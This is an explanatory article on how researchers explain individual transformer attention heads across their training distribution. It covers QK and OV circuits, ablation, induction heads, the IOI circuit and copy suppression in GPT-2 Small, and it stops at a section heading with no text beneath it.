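# Explaining an Attention Head Across Its Full Training Distribution

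## What an attention head computes, and what it means to explain one

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer handles text as a row of positions, and its attention heads carry information from one position to another. GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still use as a standard test case, has 144 heads. Meta's Llama-3.1 70B has 5,120. Researchers have published descriptions of many individual heads, such as one that links verbs to their objects and another that continues repeated phrases. Most of these descriptions are based on a single task or a few striking texts. Explaining a head across its full training distribution means describing what it does on all the text the model was trained on, or in practice on a large random sample of ordinary text.

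### Tokens, logits and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries in GPT-2). An embedding matrix maps each token to a vector. The residual stream at each position is a running total that starts as this vector, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Attention layers consist of heads. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers consist of neurons and process each position separately. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the total at each position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of these exponentials, so the results are positive and add up to one.

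Researchers can study heads one at a time because layers add to the residual stream and never overwrite it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) set out the notation that most later work on heads follows, and showed that the heads in a layer run independently, each adding its own vector to the stream. The logits are therefore also a sum, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes as one term for the token's own embedding, one for every head and one for every MLP layer. Normalisation breaks exact additivity because models rescale the stream before reading from it. Analysts work around this by holding the scale factor at its value from the original run.

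### Where a head attends and what it moves

A head has four weight matrices: W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. At position i the head multiplies the stream vector xᵢ by W_Q to get a query. At every position j up to and including i it multiplies xⱼ by W_K to get a key and by W_V to get a value. (Later positions are off limits, since the model has to predict them.) The dot product of the query with a key, divided by the square root of the vectors' length d, is the attention score for that pair of positions. Softmax over the scores gives the attention pattern, a set of weights that sum to one. The head adds up the values in those proportions, and W_O maps the result back into the stream. In two lines:

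aᵢⱼ = softmax over j of ( xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ / √d ), where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ, where W_OV = W_O W_V

As the formulas show, the four matrices act only in pairs, and Elhage and colleagues built their analysis on this fact. The QK circuit determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit determines what it writes once it attends there. The OV circuit acts on each source position separately, so two later positions that give the same weight to the same source receive the same vector from it. To show how separate the two circuits are, Elhage and colleagues suggest a thought experiment in which we run the model once, save every attention pattern, and then run it again with those patterns frozen. In a model with only attention layers, the logits on the second run are a linear function of the tokens, because all the non-linearity was in computing where to attend.

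### A head worked by hand

In this example, the input is the three tokens "cat and the", the residual stream has two coordinates, and the only candidates for the next token are "cat" and "dog". The stream vectors that reach the head are (2, 0) for "cat", (0, 1) for "and" and (1, 1) for "the". W_Q and W_V leave vectors unchanged, W_K flips the sign of the second coordinate, and W_O swaps the two coordinates. At the last position, "the", the query is (1, 1), and d is 2.

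| Source | Key | Score | Score ÷ √2 | e to that power | Weight | OV circuit writes | Weight × write |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (2, 0) | 2 | 1.41 | 4.11 | 0.73 | (0, 2) | (0, 1.47) |
| and | (0, −1) | −1 | −0.71 | 0.49 | 0.09 | (1, 0) | (0.09, 0) |
| the | (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.18 | (1, 1) | (0.18, 0.18) |

The powers of e add up to 5.61, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. The last column sums to the head's output, (0.27, 1.65). Suppose the unembedding is the identity, so the first coordinate is the logit of "cat" and the second is the logit of "dog". The head then raises the logit of "cat" by 0.27 and the logit of "dog" by 1.65. Before the head runs, the stream at "the" is (1, 1), so the two words are equally likely. Afterwards it is (1.27, 2.65), and softmax gives "dog" a probability of 0.80.

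The table also shows that the source token "cat" contributed 1.47 of the 1.65 push towards "dog", and "the" contributed 0.18. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), a study of how models recall facts, applies this split by source token to real heads.

### Measuring what a head contributes

The values 0.27 for "cat" and 1.65 for "dog" came from applying the logit lens to the head's output. The logit lens multiplies an internal vector by the unembedding matrix to show which next tokens the vector promotes. The vector can be the whole stream at some layer or the output of a single component such as a head, in which case the method is usually called direct logit attribution. The lens assumes that the middle of the network uses the same coordinates as the end, which is often false. In one example from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), the logit lens produces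 nothing interpretable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B.

Cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave "dog" a probability of 0.80 and the text continues with "dog", the loss is −ln 0.80 ≈ 0.22. Training lowers the average loss.

Researchers measure a head's contribution by ablation, which means removing or replacing its output and seeing how much the loss rises. Zero ablation sets the output to zeros. In the example, the stream stays at (1, 1), the probability of "dog" falls back to 0.50 and the loss rises by 0.47 to −ln 0.50 = 0.69. Mean ablation replaces the output with the head's average output over a corpus. If that average is (0.2, 0.6), the stream becomes (1.2, 1.6), the probability of "dog" is 0.60 and the loss is 0.51, which is 0.29 higher than with the head intact.

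The gap between 0.47 and 0.29 is the part of the head's contribution that stays the same from text to text. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) writes a head's output as a mean plus a deviation that depends on the input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation, which is normally the part of interest when asking how a head responds to text. Zero ablation can also push later layers into states that never occur in normal operation, so some of the measured damage may be an artefact, as Ferrando and colleagues warn. However, in preliminary experiments for *Thinking Sparks!*, mean ablation often failed to distinguish one group of heads from another. The study used zero ablation and treated the results only as evidence of what happens under complete removal. A third option is resampling, which replaces the head's output with its output on another, randomly chosen text. *Differentiation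 and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) does this by shifting the outputs by one text within a batch of 25.

Loss depends only on the probability given to the token that came next, while KL divergence compares the original model's full probability distribution π with the altered model's π′ by summing π ln(π/π′) over the vocabulary. For the mean ablation above, it is 0.80 × ln(0.80/0.60) + 0.20 × ln(0.20/0.40) = 0.09. KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Altering a head that helps on half of a corpus and hurts on the other half can therefore have almost no effect on average loss but still produce a large average KL divergence.

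A head's direct effect reaches the logits without passing through later layers. Its indirect effect runs through later layers that read its output, and its total effect includes both. Suppose a head's direct effect on the "dog" logit is 1.65, and a later layer adds 0.3 to that logit when the head is running and 1.0 when the head is zero-ablated. The indirect effect is then 0.3 − 1.0 = −0.7, and the total is 0.95. *Successor Heads* (2023) measures the direct effect by running the model unchanged through its last layer, then subtracting the head's output from the residual stream and adding the ablated output. It measures the total effect by replacing the output at the head itself and recomputing everything downstream.

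The negative indirect effect in that example is realistic. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared ablation with the logit lens for whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model, using prompts that call for a fact. They expected ablation to show at least as large an effect, since removing a layer should also harm whatever depends on it. For most prompts and layers, it showed a smaller one. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its own contribution and offset part of the damage. A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a component was idle.

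### Induction heads

The induction head is the best-known kind of head and the one researchers most often try new methods on. On text of the form A B … A, an induction head at the second A attends to B and raises the logit of B. For example, given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the logit of "sat".

The head cannot find B from B's own embedding alone, because that embedding contains no information about the A before it. Elhage and colleagues, who discovered these heads in small two-layer models, traced the mechanism to a pair of heads in different layers. A head in the first layer attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward, so the stream at B now also contains "the previous token was A". In the second layer, the induction head's key at B includes this information, and its query at the second A contains "the current token is A". The key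 and query match, so B gets a high attention score, and the OV circuit copies B to the output. If A has not occurred before, the head attends to the first token of the text and does nothing. A position that receives spare attention in this way is called an attention sink.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal test for induction heads. The test uses a repeated sequence of random tokens. A head counts as an induction head if it attends back to tokens that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and its output raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Random tokens make the test strict because knowing which words usually go together doesn't help.

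Olsson and colleagues also argued that induction heads might account for most of a model's in-context learning, which they defined as the fall in loss from early to late positions in a text. Their evidence, from 34 models, was strong and causal for small attention-only models but mostly correlational for large ones. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, ablated heads in 12 models and found that performance on tasks taught by a few examples in the prompt depends mainly on function vector heads, a different group whose outputs encode the task. Many of these heads act as induction heads early in training and become function vector heads later. The two studies use "in-context learning" to mean different things, so the later result narrows the earlier claim without refuting it.

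### Pattern, output and effect

Published explanations of heads pursue at least three aims, and writers often slide from one to another.

Some work describes the attention pattern. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026), for example, generates short programs that predict where a head will attend, and scores each program by how far its predicted pattern overlaps with the real one. Even a program with a perfect score would not explain what the head writes. In the worked example, removing the swap in W_O leaves the attention pattern unchanged, with 0.73 on "cat", but changes the output to (1.65, 0.27), so the head promotes "cat" instead of "dog". The amount a head moves can also be out of proportion to the attention. Elhage and colleagues noticed that the value vectors at a head's resting positions tend to be small, so they plotted patterns with each weight multiplied by the length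 of the value vector. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) scores heads by what they add to the logits of an answer. According to the paper, this score reduces to one based on attention alone if the OV circuit's output is the same at every source position, but the output is seldom the same in real text.

Other work describes a head's output. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) multiply a head's OV matrix by the embedding and unembedding matrices to score every pair of tokens, without running the model on any text. The scores show, for instance, whether attending to "France" would raise the logit of "Paris". They describe the head's effect if it attends to a given token, but how often it attends to a country in practice depends on the QK circuit and the corpus.

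The remaining aim is to describe the head's effect on predictions, which can't be determined from its attention pattern or output alone. Adding 1.65 logits to a token raises its probability to 0.84 if it was 0.5, but only to 0.9998 if it was already 0.999. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review how the field came to use ablation to measure this effect. An early influence was Jain and Wallace's 2019 finding, mostly in recurrent networks with an attention layer, that very different attention weights could give the same predictions. Kadem and Zheng conclude that attention patterns are good for forming hypotheses, but only intervention can test whether a pattern drives behaviour. They also note that when two heads do the same job, removing either one has little effect, although removing both may have a large one. Ablation also measures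 only the size of an effect, so we can't infer what a head does from the fact that removing it raises the loss by 0.01.

### Why a head is harder to summarise than a neuron

An MLP neuron's activation at each position is a single number, and whenever the neuron fires, it adds a multiple of the same fixed vector to the residual stream. This gives a researcher an obvious way to choose which texts to read. They can sort a corpus by activation, read the texts at the top and guess at a label, though the guess is sometimes wrong.

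*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026), a report on an Anthropic tool for browsing heads, names three obstacles to explaining a head: it combines two circuits, has high rank, and acts across a whole context. Because there are two circuits, a label has to cover both a rule for attending and a rule for writing. Because the rank is high, the output can vary in as many as d independent directions, where d is typically 64 or 128, so one head can write quite different things at different times. And because each attention weight belongs to a pair of positions, a text of 1,000 tokens contains 500,500 attention weights for a given head, compared with 1,000 activations for a given neuron.

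Those weights also depend on each other. Softmax makes them sum to one, so the weight on a token can drop because another token scored higher. Luger and colleagues point out that a head could follow a priority rule, attending to one kind of token if it is present and otherwise to another, by scoring the preferred kind higher. They add that a study of single pairs would miss this rule.

Working from the weights avoids sampling, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table of how the OV circuit maps each input token to each output token has 2.5 billion entries. Beyond the first layer, the table is also an idealisation, because the vectors that reach the head contain much that earlier layers have added to the token embeddings. A head may also be polysemantic, meaning it performs several unrelated behaviours, and a single behaviour may be spread over several heads (attention superposition).

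### What a full-distribution explanation claims

A complete claim about a head on its full distribution states which inputs trigger the head, what the head does in response, and what share of ordinary text this account holds for. An induction head is triggered when the current token has occurred before. It then attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence and raises that token's logit. This account doesn't include the share. Olsson and colleagues' test on random tokens establishes that the head can do induction, but it doesn't measure how much of what the head does on real text is induction.

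Testing on real text only partly solves this problem. Luger and colleagues compute an induction score on an ordinary dataset by averaging the attention the head pays over all the pairs of positions where literal induction would call for it. A score of 0.9 would mean that the head nearly always responds when the trigger is present. But the head might be equally active on texts that contain no repetition, so a high score doesn't show that induction is most of what it does. A full explanation requires measuring how much of everything the head does fits the description.

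That share depends on what is counted. Counting positions gives equal weight to the many places where the head does almost nothing. The alternative is to weight by effect. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2024) does this, and attributes 76.9% of the effect of one head in GPT-2 Small to lowering the logits of tokens that earlier layers were about to repeat. Its measure, effect explained, compares two KL divergences averaged over a corpus, one from mean-ablating the head and one from an ablation that preserves only the proposed mechanism. If the first is 0.09 and the second is 0.02, the mechanism explains 1 − 0.02/0.09, or 78%, of the effect. A mechanism can score high even when its trigger is not fully specified. McDougall and colleagues, for example, say they do not explain precisely when the mechanism acts or how strongly.

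Researchers often study a head on a substitute for the model's training corpus. OpenAI never released WebText, the collection of web pages on which it trained GPT-2, so McDougall and colleagues, like most people who study that model, use an outside reconstruction called OpenWebText. The training data for many other models is also private, which Elhelo and Geva give as one reason to work from weights. In such cases, a percentage reported "on the training distribution" is measured on text that only resembles it. The resemblance is likely to be weakest for rare kinds of text, and a head may have a use there of which the substitute contains very few examples.

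## Evidence from narrow tasks and chosen examples

In a typical case study of attention heads, a researcher picks a behaviour, writes prompts that call for it, finds the heads whose removal changes the result, and names each head after its role. Other researchers start from a component, collect the texts that activate it most, and look for what those texts have in common. Both methods examine a small, carefully selected part of what a component does.

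### From template to name

The standard example is indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced through GPT-2 Small in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". Wang and colleagues wrote 15 templates and filled them with random names, places and objects, each one token long. Their score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", and it averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

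To find the heads responsible, they paired each prompt with a copy in which three unrelated names replace the original ones. The copy keeps the grammar but has no right answer. They ran the model on both versions. Then they ran the original again with one head's output taken from the copy, and let the change reach the logits through the residual stream and the MLP layers while holding every other head at its original output. If the logit difference falls, the head was directly helping to choose "Mary". This technique, path patching, singled out three heads at the last position: 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. (Head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.)

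Wang and colleagues tested these three heads further and called them name movers. On average, the heads gave 0.59 of their attention to "Mary". The more attention a head gave to a name, the more it raised that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. Wang and colleagues also passed names directly through each head's OV circuit. The input name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

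They then worked backwards to the heads that the name movers depend on. Some heads are active at the second "John" and detect that the name has occurred before. Others, the S-inhibition heads (S for subject), carry this information to the last position and steer the name movers' attention away from "John". The complete circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all attention heads outside it, 87% of the logit difference remained.

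That figure is weaker support than it looks, because a smaller circuit that left out two of the seven classes did about as well. Surprisingly, when Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers from the model at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They identified eight of these backup name movers, most of which had contributed little to the task before the removal.

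### Heads that push against the right answer

Patching two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, instead increased the logit difference. Like the name movers, these heads attend to "Mary", but their OV circuits lower the logit of whatever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers. They speculated that the heads make the model's predictions less confident because confident mistakes produce high cross-entropy loss.

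Olsson and colleagues had found something similar on a quite different input. They used a random-token test to score each head separately on prefix matching and on copying, with copying scored from −1 to 1. In their models with more than 16 layers, a few heads did well on prefix matching but had negative copying scores. On text of the form A B … A, such a head finds B and makes it less likely as the next token. They listed these "anti-copying prefix-search" heads among their unexplained curiosities, and later writers call them anti-induction heads.

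The literature now described two kinds of head, one apparently involved in handling names and the other in handling repeated sequences. An appendix to the IOI study contained a hint that they were related. On repeated random tokens, the negative name movers also lowered the logit of the correct next token.

McDougall and colleagues followed this up across GPT-2, Pythia (a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI) and other families. They scored each head on how far it directly lowered the logit of the correct name in IOI and of the correct token in a repeated random sequence. They report a strong correlation among heads with positive scores on both, but they show it as a plot and give no coefficient. They explain that both labels describe copy suppression, in which a head lowers the logit of a token that earlier layers have promoted and that already appears in the text. In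 IOI, the name movers have already promoted "Mary", and on repeated random tokens, induction heads have already promoted B. The correct answer in both tasks is a token that has appeared before, so a head that suppresses repetition will look like one that suppresses correct answers.

The correlation covers only heads that suppress in both tasks, so it can't show that every head that suppresses in one also suppresses in the other. In a follow-up that compared anti-induction scores with suppression on ordinary web text, McDougall and colleagues found heads that did only one of the two, but none that suppressed in one setting and promoted in the other. In Meta's Llama-2 models, the direct effects of heads on IOI were much smaller, with no division into positive and negative heads. The study traced the mechanism in detail only for head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small. The case for a single algorithm is strong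 for that head, but for the larger models it rests on similar behaviour.

### The texts that activate a unit most

Researchers who look at a component's strongest examples don't have to choose a task in advance. However, their choice of corpus can determine the explanation they reach, as *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed for BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The study concerns neurons rather than attention heads. "Neuron" here means one of the 768 coordinates of the vector that BERT's last layer produces for a sentence.

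Bolukbasi and colleagues took 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages in a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For a given neuron, they sorted the sentences in each corpus by activation and read the top ten. For neuron 221, the top sentences in the Quora data were questions about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, they were historical statements that began with a date, and in the novels, they described people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher with only one of these corpora would have had a clear label for the neuron and no reason to doubt it.

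To see how general this was, pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set was a top ten or a random draw. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' top tens, but in only 14% of the random draws. Across the four corpora, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns. The annotators also read top tens for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of the 768 coordinates, and found patterns in 82% of them. A consistent top ten is therefore poor evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit, since an arbitrary direction produces one about as often.

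Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes:

- **The corpora differ.** Each occupies its own region of BERT's vector space, to the point that a simple linear classifier can usually tell which corpus a sentence came from. The sentences that lie furthest along a direction in one corpus need not resemble those that lie furthest along it in another.
- **BERT places similar sentences close together.** The ten sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to be neighbours, and neighbours tend to share a topic whether or not the direction encodes it.
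- **Annotators see patterns that may not be there.** The most sceptical annotator found 0.56 patterns per set and the most generous found 1.6.

Some directions did keep a meaning across corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a token's frequency rose or fell steadily as a neuron's activation increased. It did for 23% to 30% of neuron–token pairs in any one corpus, and for 1.9% of pairs in all four corpora.

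These percentages can't be assumed to hold for attention heads, but the same problem arises when a head is interpreted from the texts on which it attends most sharply. Ten sentences are 0.006% of the Quora data. A pattern in them describes the extreme end of one corpus, and the unit may behave differently in the middle of its range, where most text lies.

### Successor heads, checked on ordinary text

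*Successor Heads* is unusual because it started from a narrow test and then measured how well the resulting label fits natural text. The test uses tokens with a natural order, such as numbers, days, months and letters. It runs each token through the model's embedding, its first MLP layer, a head's OV circuit and then the unembedding. A head succeeds on "Monday" if the result gives "Tuesday" a higher score than every other day. Heads that succeed on more than half of the tokens count as successor heads. The study found them in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with between 31 million and 12 billion parameters.

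The analysis covered the strongest such head in Pythia-1.4B, head 12.0, in some depth. A sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a vector as a sum of a few learned directions called features, found features for the last digit of a token's place in its sequence. The feature for 2, for example, is present in "2", "32", "February" and "twelve". Subtracting the feature for 5 from the vector for "fifth" and adding the feature for 7 makes the head favour "eighth". When the new digit was higher than the old one, such edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months. They worked much less well when it was lower, because the head favours later members of a sequence over earlier ones, a bias that the features don't account for.

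To check the head on natural text, the study drew 128 random passages of 512 tokens from the Pile, EleutherAI's training corpus for Pythia. At each position, it mean-ablated the head's direct effect and recorded whether the loss on the next token rose. It then grouped the positions where the head had helped according to how the correct next token related to the tokens the head attended to. Succession accounted for 38.2% of the total reduction in loss. Another 28.7% fitted none of the categories, and three other behaviours made up the remaining third.

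As the bias in the weights would suggest, one of these was a preference for later members of a sequence, even when they were not the next one, and another was copying. The third, completing acronyms, had no counterpart in the original test. After a phrase like "Medical Research Council Technology (", the head helps to predict "MR". A test made of ordered tokens couldn't have revealed this, however many tokens it included.

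Succession is therefore this head's largest single function, but it accounts for well under half of the head's measured benefit. The 38.2% figure is also rough. The sorting rule counts a position as succession if the correct token is the successor of any of the five tokens the head attended to most, without checking whether the head used that token. The total excludes every position where the head made the prediction worse.

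### "Does this here" and "is for this"

The IOI experiments firmly support a claim like "head 10.7 lowers the logit of the correct name in these prompts". The name "negative name mover" suggests the broader claim that lowering the logits of names is the head's general function, which the experiments could not have tested.

Path patching detects only what differs between a prompt and its altered copy. In IOI, both versions contain names in the same grammatical places, so path patching misses anything a head writes equally in both. Wang and colleagues note that their ablation removes the information about which name a head outputs but preserves the fact that it outputs a name. Their score is the difference between the logits of the two names, such as "Mary" and "John", so it doesn't change if a head lowers both by the same amount or changes any other token's logit. These choices are sensible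 for isolating a behaviour, but they mean that a head could receive the same label even if nearly all its effect were on other things.

A head's label from one test may not predict what the head contributes to a new task. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 in the IOI circuit pass the random-token test for induction, and at the second "John" they attend to the token after the first "John", as induction heads should. Later heads use their output mainly as a pointer to the position of the first "John", although an induction head would be expected to promote the token it attends to. Wang and colleagues showed this by replacing the outputs of the induction and duplicate-detecting heads with outputs from prompts where that position had changed. This did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the names but not the position did less than 8% as much.

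A head's role may also fail to carry over to another model. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 Medium, Wang and colleagues found that some of the heads that directly influenced the answer did not attend to the two names. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, says that the pair of heads in a two-layer model is sufficient for induction, but that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models with MLP layers.

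Measurements on ordinary text can support the broader claim or narrow it. In *Successor Heads*, one such measurement showed that a correct label described only part of what the head does. For head 10.7, measurements led to a more general label that replaced two narrow ones.

### What narrow tasks do well

Templates give researchers control that natural text can't. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses IOI to study GPT-2 Small's errors because the answer is a single token and the names, places, objects and sentence forms vary in known ways. Olsson and colleagues similarly use random tokens in their induction test so that word associations can't help the model.

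This control also lets researchers test predictions. The IOI circuit detects which name has occurred twice and predicts the other one, so mentioning Mary a second time should cause more errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the share of prompts on which the model gave the wrong name a higher probability rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. With an extra sentence about John instead, the share was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the increase.

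Causal contrasts can be equally clear. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) gave existing models synthetic sequences whose rules they had to infer from the prompt.

When the study zero-ablated all the induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. A 3-billion-parameter model did far worse but stayed above chance. Ablating the same number of other heads chosen at random made little or no difference.

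Narrow tests also require little compute or human labor. Olsson and colleagues averaged each head's scores over ten short random sequences, which let them score heads in models of up to 13 billion parameters at many points in training. They ran their ablations, which used 10,000 texts per head, only on small models. Yin and Steinhardt scored induction on 1,000 random sequences, without anyone having to read or label text.

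The hardest advantage to replace is sensitivity to rare behaviour. Suppose a head does something important once in every million tokens. A random sample of 65,536 tokens, the size used in *Successor Heads*, has about a 6% chance of containing even one instance, whereas a template can produce thousands. For example, Wang and colleagues found that head 0.10 of GPT-2 Small mostly attended to the current token on ordinary web text, and a reader of a random sample might well have looked no further. But when the current token is a name that has already appeared, the head attends to the earlier occurrence. They knew to look for this because the head is part of the IOI circuit.

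## One head explained across a corpus: copy suppression in GPT-2 Small

Head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small lowers the logit of the correct name in IOI prompts and of the correct token in repeated random sequences. To find out what it does on ordinary text, McDougall and colleagues examined the places in OpenWebText where the head helps the model most, and calculated from its weights how it would treat every token in the vocabulary. They also removed everything from the head except their proposed mechanism and measured how much of its effect remained. As far as they knew, theirs was the first explanation of both the trigger and the effect of a language model component's main role across a whole training distribution.

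### The mechanism in one phrase

Their example is "All's fair in love and", which continues with "war". Copy suppression takes three steps:

1. Earlier layers copy "love" from the text and promote it as the next token.
2. At "and", the head responds to this prediction by attending back to "love".
3. The head writes a vector that points away from the unembedding vector of "love", which lowers the logit of "love".

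The head raises the probability of "war" by lowering the logit of "love", without changing the logit of "war". Suppose that "love" has a logit of 2 before the head runs, "war" has a logit of 1, and there are no other candidates. "War" then has a probability of 0.27. If the head subtracts 2 from the logit of "love", the probability of "war" rises to 0.73, and the loss falls from 1.31 to 0.31 when "war" is the correct next word. If the text instead repeats "love", as sometimes happens, the same change raises the loss from 0.31 to 1.31.

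An induction head's trigger is visible in the text, since anyone can check whether the current token has occurred before. Copy suppression depends on whether the model is about to predict a token that appeared earlier, which a reader can't see without looking inside the model.

### Where the head helps most

McDougall and colleagues mean-ablated the head on OpenWebText and ranked positions by how much the loss rose. The top 5% of positions accounted for half of the head's total reduction in loss. They sampled from this 5% and checked each case against three conditions, which correspond to the three steps:

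- The ten most likely next tokens, according to the logit lens on the stream entering the head, included one that had already appeared in the text.
- That token was one of the two that the head attended to most.
- It was also among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

In the sample, 80% of cases met all three. For example, after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", the head suppressed a second "Adobe", and the next word was "passwords". After "successfully stopped cocaine and", it suppressed "cocaine", and the next word was "alcohol".

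This is good evidence about the positions where the head is most useful, but those positions account for only half of its benefit, and the sample leaves out every position where the head does harm. McDougall and colleagues also don't report how often a randomly chosen position meets the three conditions, so we can't compare the 80% with a base rate.

They then separated the head's direct effect on the logits from its effect through later layers. Ablating only the direct path raised the average loss from about 3.03 by 0.0102, or about a third of one percent, which is small because a single head contributes little on average. Ablating only the indirect paths raised it by 0.0016. About half of that indirect effect came through head 11.10, the other negative head, which suppresses a token more strongly when 10.7 has not already done so. Because most of the effect on loss was direct, the rest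 of their analysis concerns the direct path.

### What the weights predict for every token

A weight analysis needs a vector to represent each token. McDougall and colleagues pass each token's embedding through the first MLP layer, with no attention to other positions, and call the result its effective embedding. They use this instead of the embedding itself because GPT-2 Small seems to stop relying on the embedding early. When they subtracted the embedding from the residual stream just after the first MLP layer, the average loss over 3,000 documents fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044, so the MLP layer's output was evidently enough to identify the token by that point.

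For the OV circuit, they compute

W_U W_OV MLP₀(W_E)

where W_E is the embedding matrix, MLP₀ is the first MLP layer and W_U is the unembedding matrix. The product is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The column for "love" lists what the head would add to each token's logit if it gave all its attention to a position that contained only "love". The diagonal entry is the effect on "love" itself, and copy suppression requires this entry to be strongly negative.

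For 84.70% of tokens, the diagonal entry was among the ten most negative in its column. With about 50,000 entries in a column, that would happen by chance about 0.02% of the time. For 98.86% of tokens, it was in the most negative 5%. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of", "that", "their" and "the".

The QK circuit requires a different input on the query side, because the head is supposed to respond to what the model is about to predict and not to the token at the current position. McDougall and colleagues use the unembedding vector of each token as the query and the effective embedding of each token as the key:

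W_U W_QK MLP₀(W_E)

The row for "love" gives the attention score each possible source token would receive when the model is predicting "love". In 95.72% of rows, the diagonal entry was the largest, meaning that an earlier copy of the predicted token would receive a higher score than any other token in the vocabulary.

Because GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, the head might simply attend to tokens that match the current one, and the unembedding vectors might work as queries only because they are also embeddings. McDougall and colleagues tested this by using effective embeddings for the queries as well as the keys. This should have improved the results if the head matched tokens, but the median rank of the diagonal entry worsened from 1 to between 64 and 79, depending on the exact form of the embedding. Head 3.0, which does attend to duplicates of the current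 token, showed the opposite pattern, with a median rank of 2 for embedding queries and more than 1,900 for unembedding queries.

Both tables assume that each position contains information about only one token, which is never quite true. To see how much this matters for the OV circuit, McDougall and colleagues took all pairs of positions in a sample of OpenWebText where the head's attention was above 10%. In 78.24% of these pairs, the source token was among the ten tokens that the head suppressed most. That is close enough to 84.70% to show that the OV table describes what the head writes on real text. A later experiment showed that the QK table held up less well.

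### An ablation that keeps only copy suppression

McDougall and colleagues use copy suppression-preserving ablation (CSPA) to measure how much of the head's total effect this mechanism accounts for. CSPA deletes everything the head does except copy suppression.

At each position in the text, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model normally and record the vector that the head contributes from each source position.
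2. Apply the logit lens to the stream entering the head, and rank the source tokens by how likely the model thinks each one is to come next.
3. Keep the vectors from the top 5% of source tokens. Replace all the others with their averages over the corpus.
4. From each vector that remains, keep only the part that lies along the unembedding vector of its own source token, and only if that part is negative.
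5. Send the altered output directly to the logits, and compare the model's new predictions with the original ones.

Step 3 restricts the QK side by deleting any effect of attending to a token that the model wasn't predicting. At a position with 400 source tokens, it keeps the vectors from 20. In "All's fair in love and", it keeps the vector from "love" and replaces the rest with averages.

Step 4 restricts the OV side. Suppose the unembedding vector for "love" is (0.6, 0.8) and the head's vector from "love" is (−2, −1). Their dot product is −2, so the part along the unembedding vector is −2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−1.2, −1.6). CSPA keeps this part and discards the remainder, (−0.8, 0.6), which could affect other tokens. If the dot product were positive, the head would be promoting "love", and CSPA would discard the part along the unembedding vector too.

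The comparison in step 5 gives the effect explained. With D_CSPA as the average KL divergence after CSPA, and D_MA as the average after mean-ablating the head's direct effect,

effect explained = 1 − D_CSPA / D_MA

CSPA explained 76.9% of head 10.7's effect. The QK restriction alone preserved 95.2%, and the OV restriction alone preserved 81.1%. Discarding the contributions of 19 out of 20 source tokens therefore removed less than 5% of the effect, and most of the shortfall came from discarding what the head writes in other directions. McDougall and colleagues also sorted positions into 100 groups by how much damage mean ablation did, and CSPA explained 88.1% of the effect in the group with the most damage.

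The QK restriction leaves the head's attention weights unchanged and only filters which source tokens may contribute. A score of 95.2% shows that the head's effect comes almost entirely from tokens that the model was already predicting more strongly than others in the text, but not that the head attends to those tokens because the model predicts them.

### How far to trust 76.9%

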